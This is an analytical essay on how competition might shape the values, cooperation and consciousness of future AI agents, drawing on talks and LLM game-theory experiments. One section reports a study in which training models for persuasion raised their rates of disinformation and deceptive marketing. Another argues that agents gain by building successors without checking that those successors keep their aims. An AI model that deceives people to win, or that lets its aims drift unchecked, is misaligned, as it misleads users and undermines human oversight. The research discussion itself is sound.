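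Going from an 80 per cent chance that defenders have the advantage to a 20 per cent expected loss requires assuming that locusts take nearly everything if attackers have the advantage and almost nothing if defenders do. But a defensive advantage also protects locusts, who keep whatever they reach first. If they would reach a quarter of the galaxies before anyone else, the expected loss is 0.8 times 25 per cent plus 0.2 times 100 per cent, or 40 per cent. The 20 per cent estimate accounts for the danger that locusts will conquer others, but not for the possibility that they will reach empty space first.

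The most efficient structures might also be the hardest to defend. The commenter acknowledged that very large ones could be easy targets because they cannot move out of the way in time. Weapons that destroy resources without capturing them are another problem. The commenter thought there was about a 40 per cent chance that advanced agents could trigger something like *vacuum decay*, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a different physical state that would spread and destroy everything it reached. The definition of defence does not cover this, because nobody gains resources from it, but a reckless agent with few resources could still use it to destroy everyone else's.

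An advantage for defenders would help good agents most if they held their territory before the locusts arrived. It might also let them stop competing. In March 1998, Wei Dai asked Hanson whether the pressure for speed would apply only at the borders between competing regions and leave their interiors fairly untouched. In *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson replied that he doubted the interiors would stay untouched for very long, though someone would have to work out a model to see.

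### Whether selection on aims ever stops

Assadi lists three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that win but nobody wants, several powers could do the same through strong coordination, or a strong defensive advantage could let each group ignore its rivals. He compares the last condition to remote islands such as the Andamans, where some hunter-gatherers kept their way of life because farmers had no ships that could reach them. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will separate groups of galaxies in much the same way.

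If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three conditions are missing, its probability is at least the probability that all three are missing. Assadi gives no figures, but suppose, for illustration, that there is a 60 per cent chance that no suitable world government arises, a 50 per cent chance that coordination then fails too, and a 40 per cent chance that defence is also too weak. Multiplying these gives 12 per cent, which is a lower bound because a government could exist and still choose not to limit competition, or collapse after a million years. The calculation also assumes that humanity does not first die out or lose power to AI systems, so the figure should be lower if either might happen. To dismiss the possibility of an evolutionary future, one must be very confident that at least one of the conditions will hold.

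When competition stops may matter as much as whether it stops. Assadi points out that competition can change what agents value before they get a chance to end it. They might then choose their future freely, but with values that competition has altered.

He also sees reasons to think that AI systems could resist such changes. They need not die and be replaced by a generation that disagrees with them. They can use error-correcting codes to preserve detailed descriptions of their aims, and if those aims drift, someone may be able to restore an earlier version. With these tools, agents could compete as hard as anyone for millions of years and still want the same things.

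Perfect copying helps less when agents redesign themselves. To keep up, an agent may have to build a successor with a far more intelligent and differently organised mind, and it must make sure the successor will want the same things. An agent willing to give power to almost any successor can skip this check and build sooner. Similarly, a country that founds colonies it cannot control may lose them, but they may also spread its language and laws further than a more cautious country could.

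Suppose that checking reduces a lineage's growth factor by one per cent in each round of redesign, and that without checks half a per cent of successors lose the original aim in each round. Both lineages start at the same size, and losing the aim does not affect growth. After 1,000 rounds, the unchecked lineage is about 23,000 times as large as the checked one. Only 0.7 per cent of its members still have the original aim, but they outnumber the entire checked lineage by about 150 to one. Even an agent that wants as many successors as possible to share its aim does better here by tolerating some drift, although most of its successors will then want something else.

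The result depends on the figures. If checking took a tenth of a per cent of a lineage's resources, the careful lineage would have more members with the original aim, although the careless lineage would still be larger overall. If checking took no resources, carelessness would bring no advantage. Nobody knows what resources a very advanced agent would need to check a successor, and the amount might fall as agents came to understand minds better. One proponent of this argument gives a probability of more than 30 per cent that competition will go on influencing values indefinitely.

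A single government might not end the selection, because its parts can also compete with one another. A department that gains influence by taking risks may take more of them and neglect its original purpose. To prevent this, the government would have to limit competition inside itself as well as outside.

Continuing selection would make it hard for anyone to win first and carry out a fixed plan afterwards. A paperclip maximiser would have the same difficulty, because it too would have to protect its aim through every redesign. The world might then end up with a changing population of agents, somewhat like an alien species, rather than agents with one fixed aim. The same proponent guesses that such a future would be about a tenth as good, on average, as one that humans controlled. That figure is not based on a calculation, and a better estimate would require some idea of which aims and habits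 help agents to win.

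## Cooperation, affection and curiosity as ways to win

Beren Millidge argued in a December 2025 talk that much of what people hope to keep, including love, fairness and honour, helps people compete more than it hinders them. A group whose members help one another can beat individuals who fight one another, so competition favours agents that cooperate. Every such group also attracts cheats, who accept help and give none, and it lasts only if it can deter them. On his account, a large part of morality exists because it is an efficient way to deter them.

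Pessimists such as Alexander think that valuable things that make agents less competitive survive partly because competition leaves some slack. Millidge thinks slack does little to preserve them. He argues that agents under no pressure drift away from what works and, since most directions of drift are bad, end up with odd traits that nobody values. He traces human kindness instead to hard competition among human ancestors.

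### When cheating stops paying

The standard model of cooperation among selfish agents is the repeated *prisoner's dilemma*. Suppose two traders exchange goods each season, and each can send sound goods or cheat by sending rubbish. If both send sound goods, each gains 3. If only one cheats, the cheat gains 5 and the honest trader gains 0. If both cheat, each gains 1. In a single exchange, a trader always gains more by cheating: 5 instead of 3 if the other is honest, and 1 instead of 0 if the other cheats.

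Now suppose the two traders have a chance *d* of trading again after each season, and each stays honest until the other cheats, then always cheats. A trader who stays honest can expect 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + …, or 3/(1 − *d*). A trader who cheats gets 5 at once and 1 in each later season, for an expected total of 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Honesty is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − *d*) + *d*, so *d* must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. If the chance of another season is 80 per cent, a trader can expect 15 from staying honest and 9 from cheating.

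The result changes if one trader is much stronger. If the stronger trader can still seize enough to gain 2.9 when both cheat, its threshold becomes (5 − 3)/(5 − 2.9), or about 0.95, so it must expect about 21 seasons of trade, compared with two for an equal. With an 80 per cent chance of another season, it would expect to gain 16.6 by cheating and only 15 by trading honestly. If it gained 3 or more when both cheat, no prospect of future trade would keep it honest, however much the weaker trader wanted a deal.

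Cooperation also requires that cheats expect to be noticed. If the victim detects each act of cheating with probability *q*, the threshold for equal traders becomes 1/(1 + *q*). The threshold is still 0.5 if detection is certain, but if victims notice only one act of cheating in ten, *d* has to be at least 0.91.

Honesty may never get started, even where it is stable, because two traders who both expect rubbish have no reason to send anything else. Suppose many traders pair up at random, with an 80 per cent chance after each season that the pair will trade for another. An honest trader who punishes cheats earns 15 with its own kind and 4 with a cheat. A cheat earns 9 from an honest trader and 5 from another cheat. Honest traders then do better on average only if they make up more than a seventh of the population. Below that, they die out unless they meet one another more often than they would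 by chance.

### Feelings and rules as shortcuts

People don't calculate 3/(1 − *d*) for each acquaintance. Millidge regards feelings and moral rules as rough summaries of such calculations. These summaries are usually right and take almost no thought. Someone who is fond of a friend keeps helping without tracking what they get in return. From a selfish point of view, "Thou shalt not steal" is wrong in the rare case where a thief is sure to get away with it, but people who follow the rule avoid a good deal of trouble.

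Anger makes the threat of punishment believable. In the example, punishing a cheat for ever also hurts the punisher, who gets 1 a season when a reconciliation might bring 3. A cool-headed victim might make peace for this reason, and a cheat who foresaw this would have little to fear. A victim known to lose its temper is a worse target. Millidge even defends envy, because people who resent a rival's growing power may resist while they still can.

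Societies then teach these habits to newcomers in a more abstract form. He thinks kindness, duty and justice developed this way, and that philosophers later refined them into systems such as utilitarianism. He treats liberalism as a social technology that lets people who disagree set their differences aside and trade.

His account also includes curiosity and play, as ways of exploring. Suppose an agent has a source of energy that yields 10 units a round. One untried source in twenty yields 20, and the rest yield 5. If the agent tries a new source each round until it finds a good one, it will on average go through 19 poor rounds and fall 95 units behind a rival that keeps the original source. Once it finds a good source, it catches up within ten rounds and then stays ahead. But curiosity helps only while there is something left to find. If agents had already discovered every useful technology,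 it would use up resources without helping them compete, as music does.

Many mammals show affection and playfulness, and cooperation has evolved many times, so Millidge suspects that societies of AI systems might develop similar traits. A commenter on the talk replied that evolution could have solved the same problems with social instincts as different from ours as a crab's leg is from a mouse's. That would be worse for human values than for impartial value, since an unfamiliar kind of attachment might be as good as love.

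### What cooperation needs

Millidge doesn't expect these values to evolve everywhere. He lists conditions that human societies have mostly met and gives reasons why AI systems might not meet them.

Agents need roughly similar power, as the 2.9 example illustrates. Differences in power between AI systems could become far larger than those between people. But he points out that an agent can be stronger than any other single agent and still be much weaker than all the others combined. If the weaker traders band together, they can reduce what the strong one gains from hostility, and its threshold falls back towards 0.5.

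Agents must also have something to gain by cooperating. Humans want many things at different times, which gives them plenty to exchange. Millidge worries that an AI system that wants only paper clips and another that wants only staplers would find less to trade. He may be too pessimistic, because in Carlsmith's market of single-minded maximisers, even agents with nothing in common can profit from exchanging steel for electricity. They would still be rivals over how to divide whatever was left at the end.

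AI systems look better placed than humans on memory, reputation and communication. A machine could remember who behaved badly sixty years ago, which people forget. Two machines with compatible designs might also pass their internal states to each other directly instead of describing them in words. Agents that don't die can expect to keep meeting for a very long time, which brings *d* close to one. If they can inspect each other's code, *q* is also close to one.

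If better monitoring made deception impossible, however, cooperation would be secure and the traits that exist to police it would no longer be needed. Anger at cheats would disappear, and perhaps much of the sense of honour. Millidge says that many human values would disappear from such a world, "although maybe this is good". A pessimist could see this as a warning, since a society can become more cooperative while losing the feelings that first made cooperation possible.

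Agents might also stop being separate. An ancient pharaoh who sent a general to conquer new land had to worry that the general might want the throne for himself. An AI system could instead send a copy of itself and stay in close contact with it, or two systems could merge and pursue their combined aims. Millidge hopes that a growing "super-mind" would need broadly attractive values, since agents who disliked its aims would refuse to join. A commenter described a less attractive bargain, in which a super-mind that wants paper clips merges with a newcomer that wants staples and has one per cent of the bargaining power. The merged mind would care 99 per cent about paper clips and one per cent about staples. Both parties may gain, even if neither sees any worth in the other's aim.

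### Calculators

The last condition is limited computation. An agent that could analyse every case from scratch would not need affection or a rule against theft, because it could work out each time whether cheating would benefit it, and might conclude that it never did. Millidge says that such agents would have much that looks like civilisation, but no values in the sense that moral philosophers mean. Two such agents with an 80 per cent chance of meeting again would earn their 15 units each, as two friends would, but they would start cheating as soon as the chance fell to 40 per cent.

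One commenter thought this was the wrong distinction. The commenter separated caring about someone for their own sake from helping them because it is useful, and said that the second kind of help has no value as friendship, whether it comes from habit or from a fresh calculation. Learned habits are also fragile, and an agent doesn't need to be superintelligent to drop them. Someone who has used one kind of appointment calendar for five years will switch when a friend points out a better one. If the commenter is right, limited computation would preserve some useful routines among AI systems for a while, but friendship would need agents whose final aims include each other's good.

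Competition might still favour such agents. Another commenter observed that people already share a little of each other's aims, as if everyone put some weight on the gains of friends and colleagues. If each trader counts the other's gain at two-thirds of its own, mutual honesty is worth 3 + 2 = 5 to each, the same as cheating an honest partner. Sending sound goods to a cheat is worth 3.3, more than the 1.7 from cheating back. With slightly more affection than this, the two would be honest even in a single meeting, and each would collect 3, whereas two traders who cared only about their own gains would collect 1 each.

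Affection can therefore benefit agents in exactly the cases where calculation fails, provided that they can recognise who really has it. Otherwise a cheat who pretends to care takes 5 from each of them. Machines that can read each other's minds might be good at recognising affection, but they could also use the same access to prove, without any affection, that they had bound themselves to honest trade. We don't know which would take fewer resources, and how much friendship we can expect from competition depends on the answer.

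### Outside the circle

Cooperation among equals does not protect the weak. A commenter on Millidge's talk said that cooperation had produced goodness among humans of similar power, but that what humans have done to other animals "is not encouraging". Another said that people are like a single organism from a wild animal's point of view, because they respond together to any animal that strays into their territory. Firms in a price-fixing ring also keep their promises to one another, and their customers pay higher prices as a result.

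Such a world could still be good with no humans in the circle. But if many sentient beings outside the circle suffer for its benefit, how well its members treat each other is little guide to the world's total value.

In reply to commenters, Millidge accepted much of this. He claimed only that competition can produce goodness, and did in the human case, not that it does so systematically. Many competitive processes may end in cooperation, he wrote, but that cooperation need not include humans or lead to values that people consider good. This claim is more modest than the talk suggests, and it doesn't include an estimate of how often competition would produce good values.

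### Experiments on cooperation

Since 2024, several groups have put language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, into competition and counted points, donations and false claims to see whether the models cooperate or tell the truth. None tried to measure impartial value, and a population could get a perfect score without containing anyone whose life went well.

In an early experiment, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) tested agents whose strategies could pass from one generation to the next. Each of 12 agents started with ten units of a resource. In each of 12 rounds, donors decided how much to give away, and recipients got twice that amount. No pair met twice, so giving could benefit a donor only through reputation. Donors saw a short record of how the recipient and its earlier partners had behaved. The richer half survived, and six new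 agents wrote their own strategies after reading the survivors' advice. Each run lasted ten generations, and each of three models had five runs.

Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's populations grew richer over the generations, and only in three of five runs. In those three, the first generation gave away 50 to 54 per cent of its resources on average, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation collapses when initial generosity is below a threshold, much like the one-in-seven threshold among the traders, though five runs are limited evidence. GPT-4o's populations declined in every run. When donors could also spend their own resources to destroy a recipient's, Claude did somewhat better, but Gemini 1.5 Flash punished in about 14 per cent of encounters and made everyone poorer.

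Selection may not explain all of Claude's success. New agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, so the model may have tended to be generous whenever it wrote a new strategy. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge this possibility. All three models are now old, and later ones behave differently.

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models, five of them more recent than GPT-4o, in the prisoner's dilemma and three similar games. They told each model to maximise its own points. When a game was played only once, the newer models almost always defected, meaning they refused to cooperate. The researchers then tried versions in which players met the same partner repeatedly, with an 80 per cent chance of another round, or met changing partners whose records they could see. In other versions, players could let a mediator decide for them or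 sign contracts that moved points between them. The researchers also simulated selection over 1,000 steps, with models that scored more points taking over a larger share of the population.

| Arrangement | Average score, equal mix of models | Average score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| Single game | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Same partner, repeated | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Changing partners, own record visible | 0.32 | not calculated |
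| Changing partners, longer chain of records | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

A score of 0 means that the players earned what they would if all defected, and 1 what they would if all cooperated. The results support Millidge's claim. Selection destroyed the little cooperation there was in single games, but it raised the score from 0.59 to 0.99 when players met repeatedly, which requires no outside authority. Mediators and contracts scored higher than repeated meetings in the mixed population, but only because the experimenters guaranteed that everyone would be bound by them, and under unconstrained competition someone would have to provide that guarantee.

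Reputation worked less well than his account suggests, and giving players more information about past behaviour made it less effective still. The models' written reasoning also resembles that of his calculators. Tewolde and colleagues had another model classify the reasons, and the most common were the player's own payoff and the search for a stable strategy. This is weak evidence about which goals the models would pursue if left alone, since they were instructed to be selfish. But it does confirm that agents can cooperate almost perfectly without expressing any concern for each other.

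Larger and more anonymous groups did much worse. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked three models to write strategies as computer programs, with instructions to be either selfish or public-spirited. They then simulated 512 users who could copy the model and instruction chosen by someone earning more. Players saw how many others had cooperated in the last round, but not which ones.

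After 2,000 generations in groups of four, the players achieved between 57 and 91 per cent of the possible welfare, depending on the game. In groups of 64 they achieved between 4 and 23 per cent, and at least four users in five had chosen the selfish instruction. Some small groups happened to consist entirely of public-spirited players, and they did well enough for others to copy them. Larger groups also made selfishness more tempting. In one game, the experimenters doubled every contribution and divided it equally, so someone who put in one unit got half of it back in a group of four but only a thirty-second part in a group of 64. Part of the collapse in welfare therefore came from the lower return on contributing and not from anonymity as such.

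The two 2026 experiments are compatible. Selection favoured cooperation when players could respond to a known partner, and selfishness when they were anonymous in a large group. A world of trillions of AI systems might contain many interactions of both kinds.

### Experiments on honesty

Cooperation also depends on whether agents deceive the people they deal with. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated customers, voters and social-media users. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people said which they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the preferred message. In a variant, the model also learned to predict what the simulated people thought of each message.

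Training for popularity usually made the models less honest. On social media, the trained Qwen's messages beat those of its untrained version in 57.5 per cent of comparisons, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent. El and Zou found increases in nine of ten combinations of model and harmful behaviour. The exception was Llama on social media, which became more popular while the share of its messages containing disinformation fell from 7.8 per cent to 5.5 or 6.6 per cent, depending on the training method.

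The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but in the detailed results these come from different training methods. The method with the larger gain in sales raised deception by 5.7 per cent. Both deception figures are relative increases on a low base, and the 14 per cent rise took misleading sales pitches from 2.3 to 2.6 per cent of the total. Human readers preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, which supports the gain in persuasiveness.

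Agents can compete without knowing it. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set up populations of 20 agents that all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their standing instructions. Each round, every agent did the same hard arithmetic problem. Agents that went bankrupt were replaced by new ones, whose instructions were altered copies of those of the most profitable survivors. Nobody told the agents how they were paid or whether their answers were right, so they could not scheme.

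In one market, agents earned 100 units for each answer and paid a fine of 500 if it was wrong, so they had to be right four times in five to break even. Over 25 rounds, accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent. In the other market, wrong answers carried no fine, but agents paid for every token (a piece of text about as long as a short word) they wrote, and accuracy fell from 37 to 10 per cent. The surviving instructions included "Silence is mandatory". Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a version in which they replaced agents at random, which Vallinder and Hughes had not done. Accuracy then drifted upwards, if anything, so the way the model tends to rewrite instructions can't explain the fall.

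Accuracy fell in the second market even though nobody paid agents to be wrong. The model calculates better when it writes out its working, and the market charged for writing. A good trait that no one pays for can thus spread or vanish along with another trait that happens to be tied to it. Competition could accidentally spread affection in AI systems if affection turned out to be tied to something buyers want, such as reliability in a long partnership, or accidentally remove it if it were tied to slowness.

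## Consciousness, pleasure and suffering in agents selected to win

Consciousness may be another trait that nobody pays for and that survives only if it accompanies something useful. An agent is conscious if there is something it is like to be that agent, for example when it sees red or grows tired. A customer who wants a fast probe or a correct answer has no reason to care whether the agent that supplied it felt anything.

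On many theories of value, nearly everything depends on whether the winners have feelings and what those feelings are. If they feel nothing, a hedonist would see no value in their existence. Most other candidates for accidental value would be lost too, since it is hard to see what is good about affection that nobody feels or play that nobody enjoys. If the winners have feelings but mostly suffer, the result is worse than an empty universe. In Forethought's *Consciousness and Competition*, an interview from November 2025, Carlsmith says he expects biological brains to do only a tiny fraction of a mature civilisation's computing. Any remaining humans would then hardly affect the total value, however their own lives went.

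### Whether selection can remove consciousness

In his talk, Carlsmith compared consciousness to time off under a demanding employer, who allows just enough to keep people productive and would allow none to workers who didn't need it. Similarly, if unconscious agents could do the same job as conscious ones with fewer resources, the conscious agents would lose out. But nobody knows whether unconscious agents could do the same job.

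One hypothesis is that any agent that models itself and the world and keeps track of its own mental states is conscious. Competitors then couldn't shed consciousness without losing abilities they need. Carlsmith points out that even locusts would have to build excellent spaceships, and he expects them to keep becoming more intelligent. If the hypothesis is right, a ruthlessly competitive world would contain a great deal of consciousness, even though nobody had wanted it.

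Biology gives the hypothesis some support. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng (1995), in *Towards Welfare Biology*, notes that the human brain makes up two or three per cent of the body's weight and uses about 20 per cent of its energy. If consciousness takes some of that energy, it must help animals survive and reproduce enough to make up for it, or mutants without it would have taken over. Ng thinks it helps because genes can't specify the best response to every situation, so a complex animal does better with a mind that surveys the situation and chooses. Young oystercatchers, for example, have to learn how to open mussels, and many slow learners die. An inborn skill would save them, but it would probably be too rigid for the other shellfish the birds eat.

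Ng concludes that all species with flexible behaviour are conscious, mainly because he finds it hard to imagine an unconscious animal choosing so flexibly. Yet he does not treat learning as proof of consciousness, because chess programs can learn from experience and a frog's spinal cord can learn a little after researchers disconnect it from the brain. He distinguishes learning from choosing, but a chess program that picks moves its makers never foresaw seems to do both. The biology is good evidence that the benefits of flexible choice outweigh its drawbacks, but much weaker evidence that flexible choice has to feel like anything.

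The rival hypothesis is that consciousness is one of several ways to do the same work, and a resource-intensive one. In the Forethought interview, Carlsmith suggests that human evolution may have produced consciousness as a solution to problems that other minds could solve differently, just as an animal might fly without feathers. Consciousness might even be a by-product with no function. He also imagines someone who doesn't understand flight building a machine that looks like a bird and flaps its wings. The machine probably won't fly, and a machine that only resembles a conscious being may likewise lack whatever makes a being conscious. Carlsmith thinks the comparison is a little unfair to AI systems, because training shapes them to solve some of the same problems that brains solve.

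If consciousness is optional and slows growth, conscious agents dwindle as the music lovers did. If it is a by-product that does not affect growth, selection neither removes nor protects it. Agents that keep redesigning themselves may then lose it, because a new design may not produce it.

Even the first hypothesis does not guarantee much consciousness. A market in mental modules, like the one in Bostrom's Mindless Outsourcers scenario, might need only one self-aware manager for a million narrow components. A questioner at Carlsmith's talk suggested that a superintelligence could start a mindless blight in every galaxy it reached. Carlsmith replied that a blight would eventually have to fight clever rivals and solve new problems, which takes intelligence, but he agreed that one might do well as long as it met no such challenge.

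Both hypotheses also assume that machines can be conscious. In the Forethought interview, Carlsmith argues for this by imagining a person who discovers that their brain is a gold computer. A silver computer running the same program would behave identically, including reporting that it is conscious, because no step in the program checks which metal it runs on. Carlsmith is fairly convinced that if the gold brain is conscious, the silver one is too. Real brains are a harder case, because neurons may depend on their chemistry in ways that no substitute could match. He doesn't think this shows that only living tissue can be conscious. But if only living tissue can, a world of competing machines would contain no experience, however well the machines model themselves.

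There may also be no sharp answer to whether such agents are conscious. Carlsmith takes seriously, but can't bring himself to believe, the view that consciousness is like life. Once biologists know that something copies itself but has no metabolism, there is nothing more to discover about whether it is "really" alive. If so, selection might leave agents with only some of the features that people associate with consciousness, and an observer could know every fact about these agents and still have to decide whether to care about them.

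### Whether efficient workers would be happy

If the winners are conscious, the value of the result depends on how they feel. *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (Bostrom, 2014), an excerpt from *Superintelligence*, considers uploads that work as efficiently as possible for the owners of capital. Bostrom warns against assuming that uploads would hate working constantly and never seeing their families again, as most people would. The owners could adjust the uploads' moods directly, with the digital equivalent of drugs or brain surgery, and would choose whichever mood made them most productive in each job.

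Human happiness is some evidence about which mood competition would favour. In worldwide surveys, people rate their happiness at an average of 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4. Studies of how often people feel good or bad give a net score of about 0.52 on a scale from −1 to 1. If moderate happiness has generally helped humans to function, it may also help similar minds. Bostrom considers this weak evidence, because a mood that suited hunter-gatherers may not suit edited minds in virtual offices. Cheerfulness may also have spread because it signalled health and popularity, in which case it might disappear once that signal was no longer useful.

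Bostrom thinks digital workers selected for productivity could end up either miserable or happy. Joyful workers may be prone to flights of fancy that most employers don't want, while anxious ones get on with the job and make fewer mistakes. At worst, he writes, life might resemble running flat out on a steep treadmill for decades, with no break until death. But digital workers needn't suffer injury or disease, and virtual palaces and beaches would be cheap. If joyful eagerness turned out to be the most productive state in most jobs, their lives might be close to paradise.

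A very small difference in output could decide between these futures. If cheerful workers multiplied even slightly faster than anxious ones, they would eventually take over, as would anxious workers if they had the advantage. Nearly every mind would then have whichever mood was more productive, regardless of how good it felt. Different jobs might also favour different moods, leaving designers happy and guards miserable, for example.

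Pleasure and pain might disappear even if consciousness remained. Bostrom suggests that a complex artificial agent might work better with an explicit formula for scoring outcomes, which needn't resemble either feeling. Ng thinks a being could in principle see colours or feel a touch without liking or disliking anything, and says its welfare would be zero. He rules this out for evolved species only by assuming that consciousness affects behaviour solely through reward and punishment, which he admits is debatable. Carlsmith considers whether pleasure might simply come with getting what one wants, but finds this harder to believe than the parallel claim about consciousness.

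### Ng's argument that suffering predominates

Animal feelings evolved under competition, and Ng argued in 1995 that animals probably experience more suffering than enjoyment. An American lobster lays about 8,500 eggs at a time, yet in a stable population only about one daughter per mother survives to breed. Ng thinks an animal that starves or gets eaten before it can mate probably has a life that is bad on balance. He added an economic model meant to show that total suffering exceeds total enjoyment, a claim he called the "Buddhist Premise".

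Ng's model addresses why animals feel pain when pleasure alone could motivate them. An animal needs success to feel better than failure, but great pleasure for success and slight pleasure for failure would achieve this. Ng proposes that feelings use up energy and tissue, and that each extra unit of intensity uses more than the last. Suppose that the resources used equal the square of the intensity, and that success has to feel ten units better than failure. A pleasure of 10 for success and no feeling for failure use 100 units of resources. A pleasure of 5 for success and a pain of 5 for failure use 25 each, or 50 together, so the arrangement that uses the fewest resources includes pain.

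That calculation assumes one failure for each success. If nine animals fail for each one that succeeds, a pleasure of 5 and a pain of 5 have a total cost of 25 plus nine times 25, or 250. The lowest-cost combination is now a pleasure of 9 and a pain of 1, with a total of 81 plus nine times 1, or 90. Ng described this as God-made fairness between species, since failure hurts less where it is more common. He still believed that the many small pains would outweigh the one large pleasure, as long as the costs of pleasure and pain rose in the same way.

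Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, found that this last step was a mistake. In the example, nine pains of 1 exactly cancel one pleasure of 9. Other cost curves can make either total pain or total pleasure larger, as the following calculation shows for nine failures per success and a required difference of 10.

| Cost of a feeling | Pleasure of the one success | Pain of each failure | Total pain of the nine failures |
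|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity to the power 4/3 | 9.99 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Intensity squared | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Intensity cubed | 7.5 | 2.5 | 22.5 |

All three curves meet Ng's original conditions, and the first is equivalent to Groff and Ng's counterexample. When the resources needed for a feeling rise slowly with its intensity, the arrangement that uses the fewest resources puts almost all the feeling into the one success. When they rise steeply, a very intense pleasure requires too much, and more of the difference has to come from pain.

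Let *f*(*x*) be the intensity of feeling that *x* units of resources produce, the same for pleasure and pain, and let *n* be the number of failures per success. Pleasure at a success uses *a* units, and pain at each failure uses *b*. Any increase in *b* is repeated across all *n* failures, so when total resource use is lowest, a small increase in *b* must add *n* times as much intensity per failure as the same increase in *a* would add to the success. The general condition is therefore *n* *f*′(*a*) = *f*′(*b*), where *f*′ is the slope of *f*.

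Total suffering exceeds total enjoyment when *n* *f*(*b*) > *f*(*a*). Replacing *n* with *f*′(*b*)/*f*′(*a*) turns this into *f*(*b*) *f*′(*b*) > *f*(*a*) *f*′(*a*). Each side is half the slope of *f*², and *b* is smaller than *a*, so suffering predominates if *f*² is concave, meaning that its slope falls as the cost rises. Ng had assumed only the weaker condition that *f* is concave. Groff and Ng found no evidence about whether *f*² is concave and concluded that evolutionary theory allows either suffering or enjoyment to predominate.

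Groff and Ng then tried a logarithmic curve, which would fit some findings in psychology. People notice the difference between lines of 10 and 11 centimetres about as easily as between lines of 100 and 110, and reported life satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income. Suppose *f*(*x*) = ln(1 + *x*) and nine animals fail for each one that succeeds. If the animals have an average budget of one unit each for feelings, the successful animal's enjoyment is 2.30 and the other nine's suffering is 0.95 in total. With an average of three units each, the enjoyment is 3.00 and the suffering is 7.19. Groff and Ng suggest that animals with more intense experiences may therefore have a worse balance, though they are unsure what the budget corresponds to in a real animal.

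Groff (2019), in *How much do wild animals suffer*, stresses that the correction does not show that enjoyment predominates in nature. Gloor (2026), in *Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments*, rejects the "Evening Out Argument", his name for the claim that evolution reduces the intensity of suffering that an animal can hardly avoid. He thinks that studying the lives of representative animals would tell us more than economic reasoning does. Feelings may also have a different function from the one in the model. Groff and Ng mention that if feelings evolved mainly to focus an animal's attention on threats and opportunities, rates of failure would matter less than how often such focus helps.

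### Whether pleasure and pain cost the same

Ng's model treats pleasure and pain of equal intensity as requiring equal resources. Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, asks whether this would hold for very efficient computers, which could use far more of the Sun's energy than animal nervous systems do. He considers "hedonium" and "dolorium", systems that produce as much pleasure or pain as possible for the energy they use. Knutsson (2017) reads Shulman as arguing that a joule could produce as many units of pleasure as of pain. Knutsson disputes the argument, but accepts that engineers could produce beings that feel more pleasure and more pain than humans can.

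Human experience seems to be evidence against the equality of pleasure and suffering. Reducing Suffering's *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?* observes that most people would not accept a few minutes of torture in return for as many minutes of the greatest joy they have known. Shulman attributes this imbalance to how events affect fitness. One meal or one mating usually adds only a little to an animal's expected number of offspring, while one encounter with a predator can reduce it to zero. Evolution could therefore have produced stronger pains than pleasures even if equally strong pleasures would have required no more energy. In that case, an engineer could build those pleasures.

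Others doubt that pleasure and pain belong on one scale. Shriver, in *The asymmetrical contributions of pleasure and pain to animal welfare*, argues from neuroscience that they are different types of experience. If so, there is no obvious reason why they should take equal resources to produce. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* raises the possibility that people act chiefly to relieve bothersome needs, so that no pleasure is better than perfect contentment. Any comparison also needs a common unit, and choosing one may involve a value judgement. Someone who calls a pleasure and a pain "equally intense" may only mean that they would accept the pain to get the pleasure.

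In unconstrained competition, nobody gains an advantage by filling a star with hedonium, so the energy that pleasure and pain require matters mainly because agents need motives, though it could matter a great deal there. In the example where the energy required rises with the square of intensity, pleasure and pain cancel exactly. Halving the energy required for pain makes total suffering twice as large as total enjoyment, and doubling it makes total suffering half as large as total enjoyment.

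### Agents that engineers can copy and edit

Much animal pain serves no purpose. A gazelle in a lion's jaws gains nothing from its agony, but it has not evolved a way to turn pain off when escape becomes impossible. An engineer could give an artificial agent that ability. If pain uses resources, agents that waste them on useless suffering will lose to agents that don't, just as agents that waste them on music will. Ng similarly explains that people feel neutral most of the time because enjoyment and suffering both use resources. Highly refined competitors might therefore feel less of either than animals do.

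Each animal has to burn itself to learn about fire, while copying could let one machine pass the lesson on to a million others. However, a developer who tests a thousand variants and keeps one produces 999 failures. Those failures may not hurt. The model assumes that animals need the prospect of a bad feeling to make them try, but a variant that runs for a minute while the developer measures its output may need no such motive, and it can stop without hunger or fear.

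Even the line between pleasure and pain may be movable in an edited agent. If an agent acts to maximise its total reward over a fixed period, adding the same amount to every reward leaves its best choices unchanged. Reducing Suffering's *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness* considers whether engineers could motivate artificial minds by "gradients of bliss", larger and smaller pleasures with no pain. Its author is unsure, and doubts that our robot descendants would be altruistic enough to adopt such a design. Under competition, they would adopt it only if it made them no less competitive than the alternatives would.

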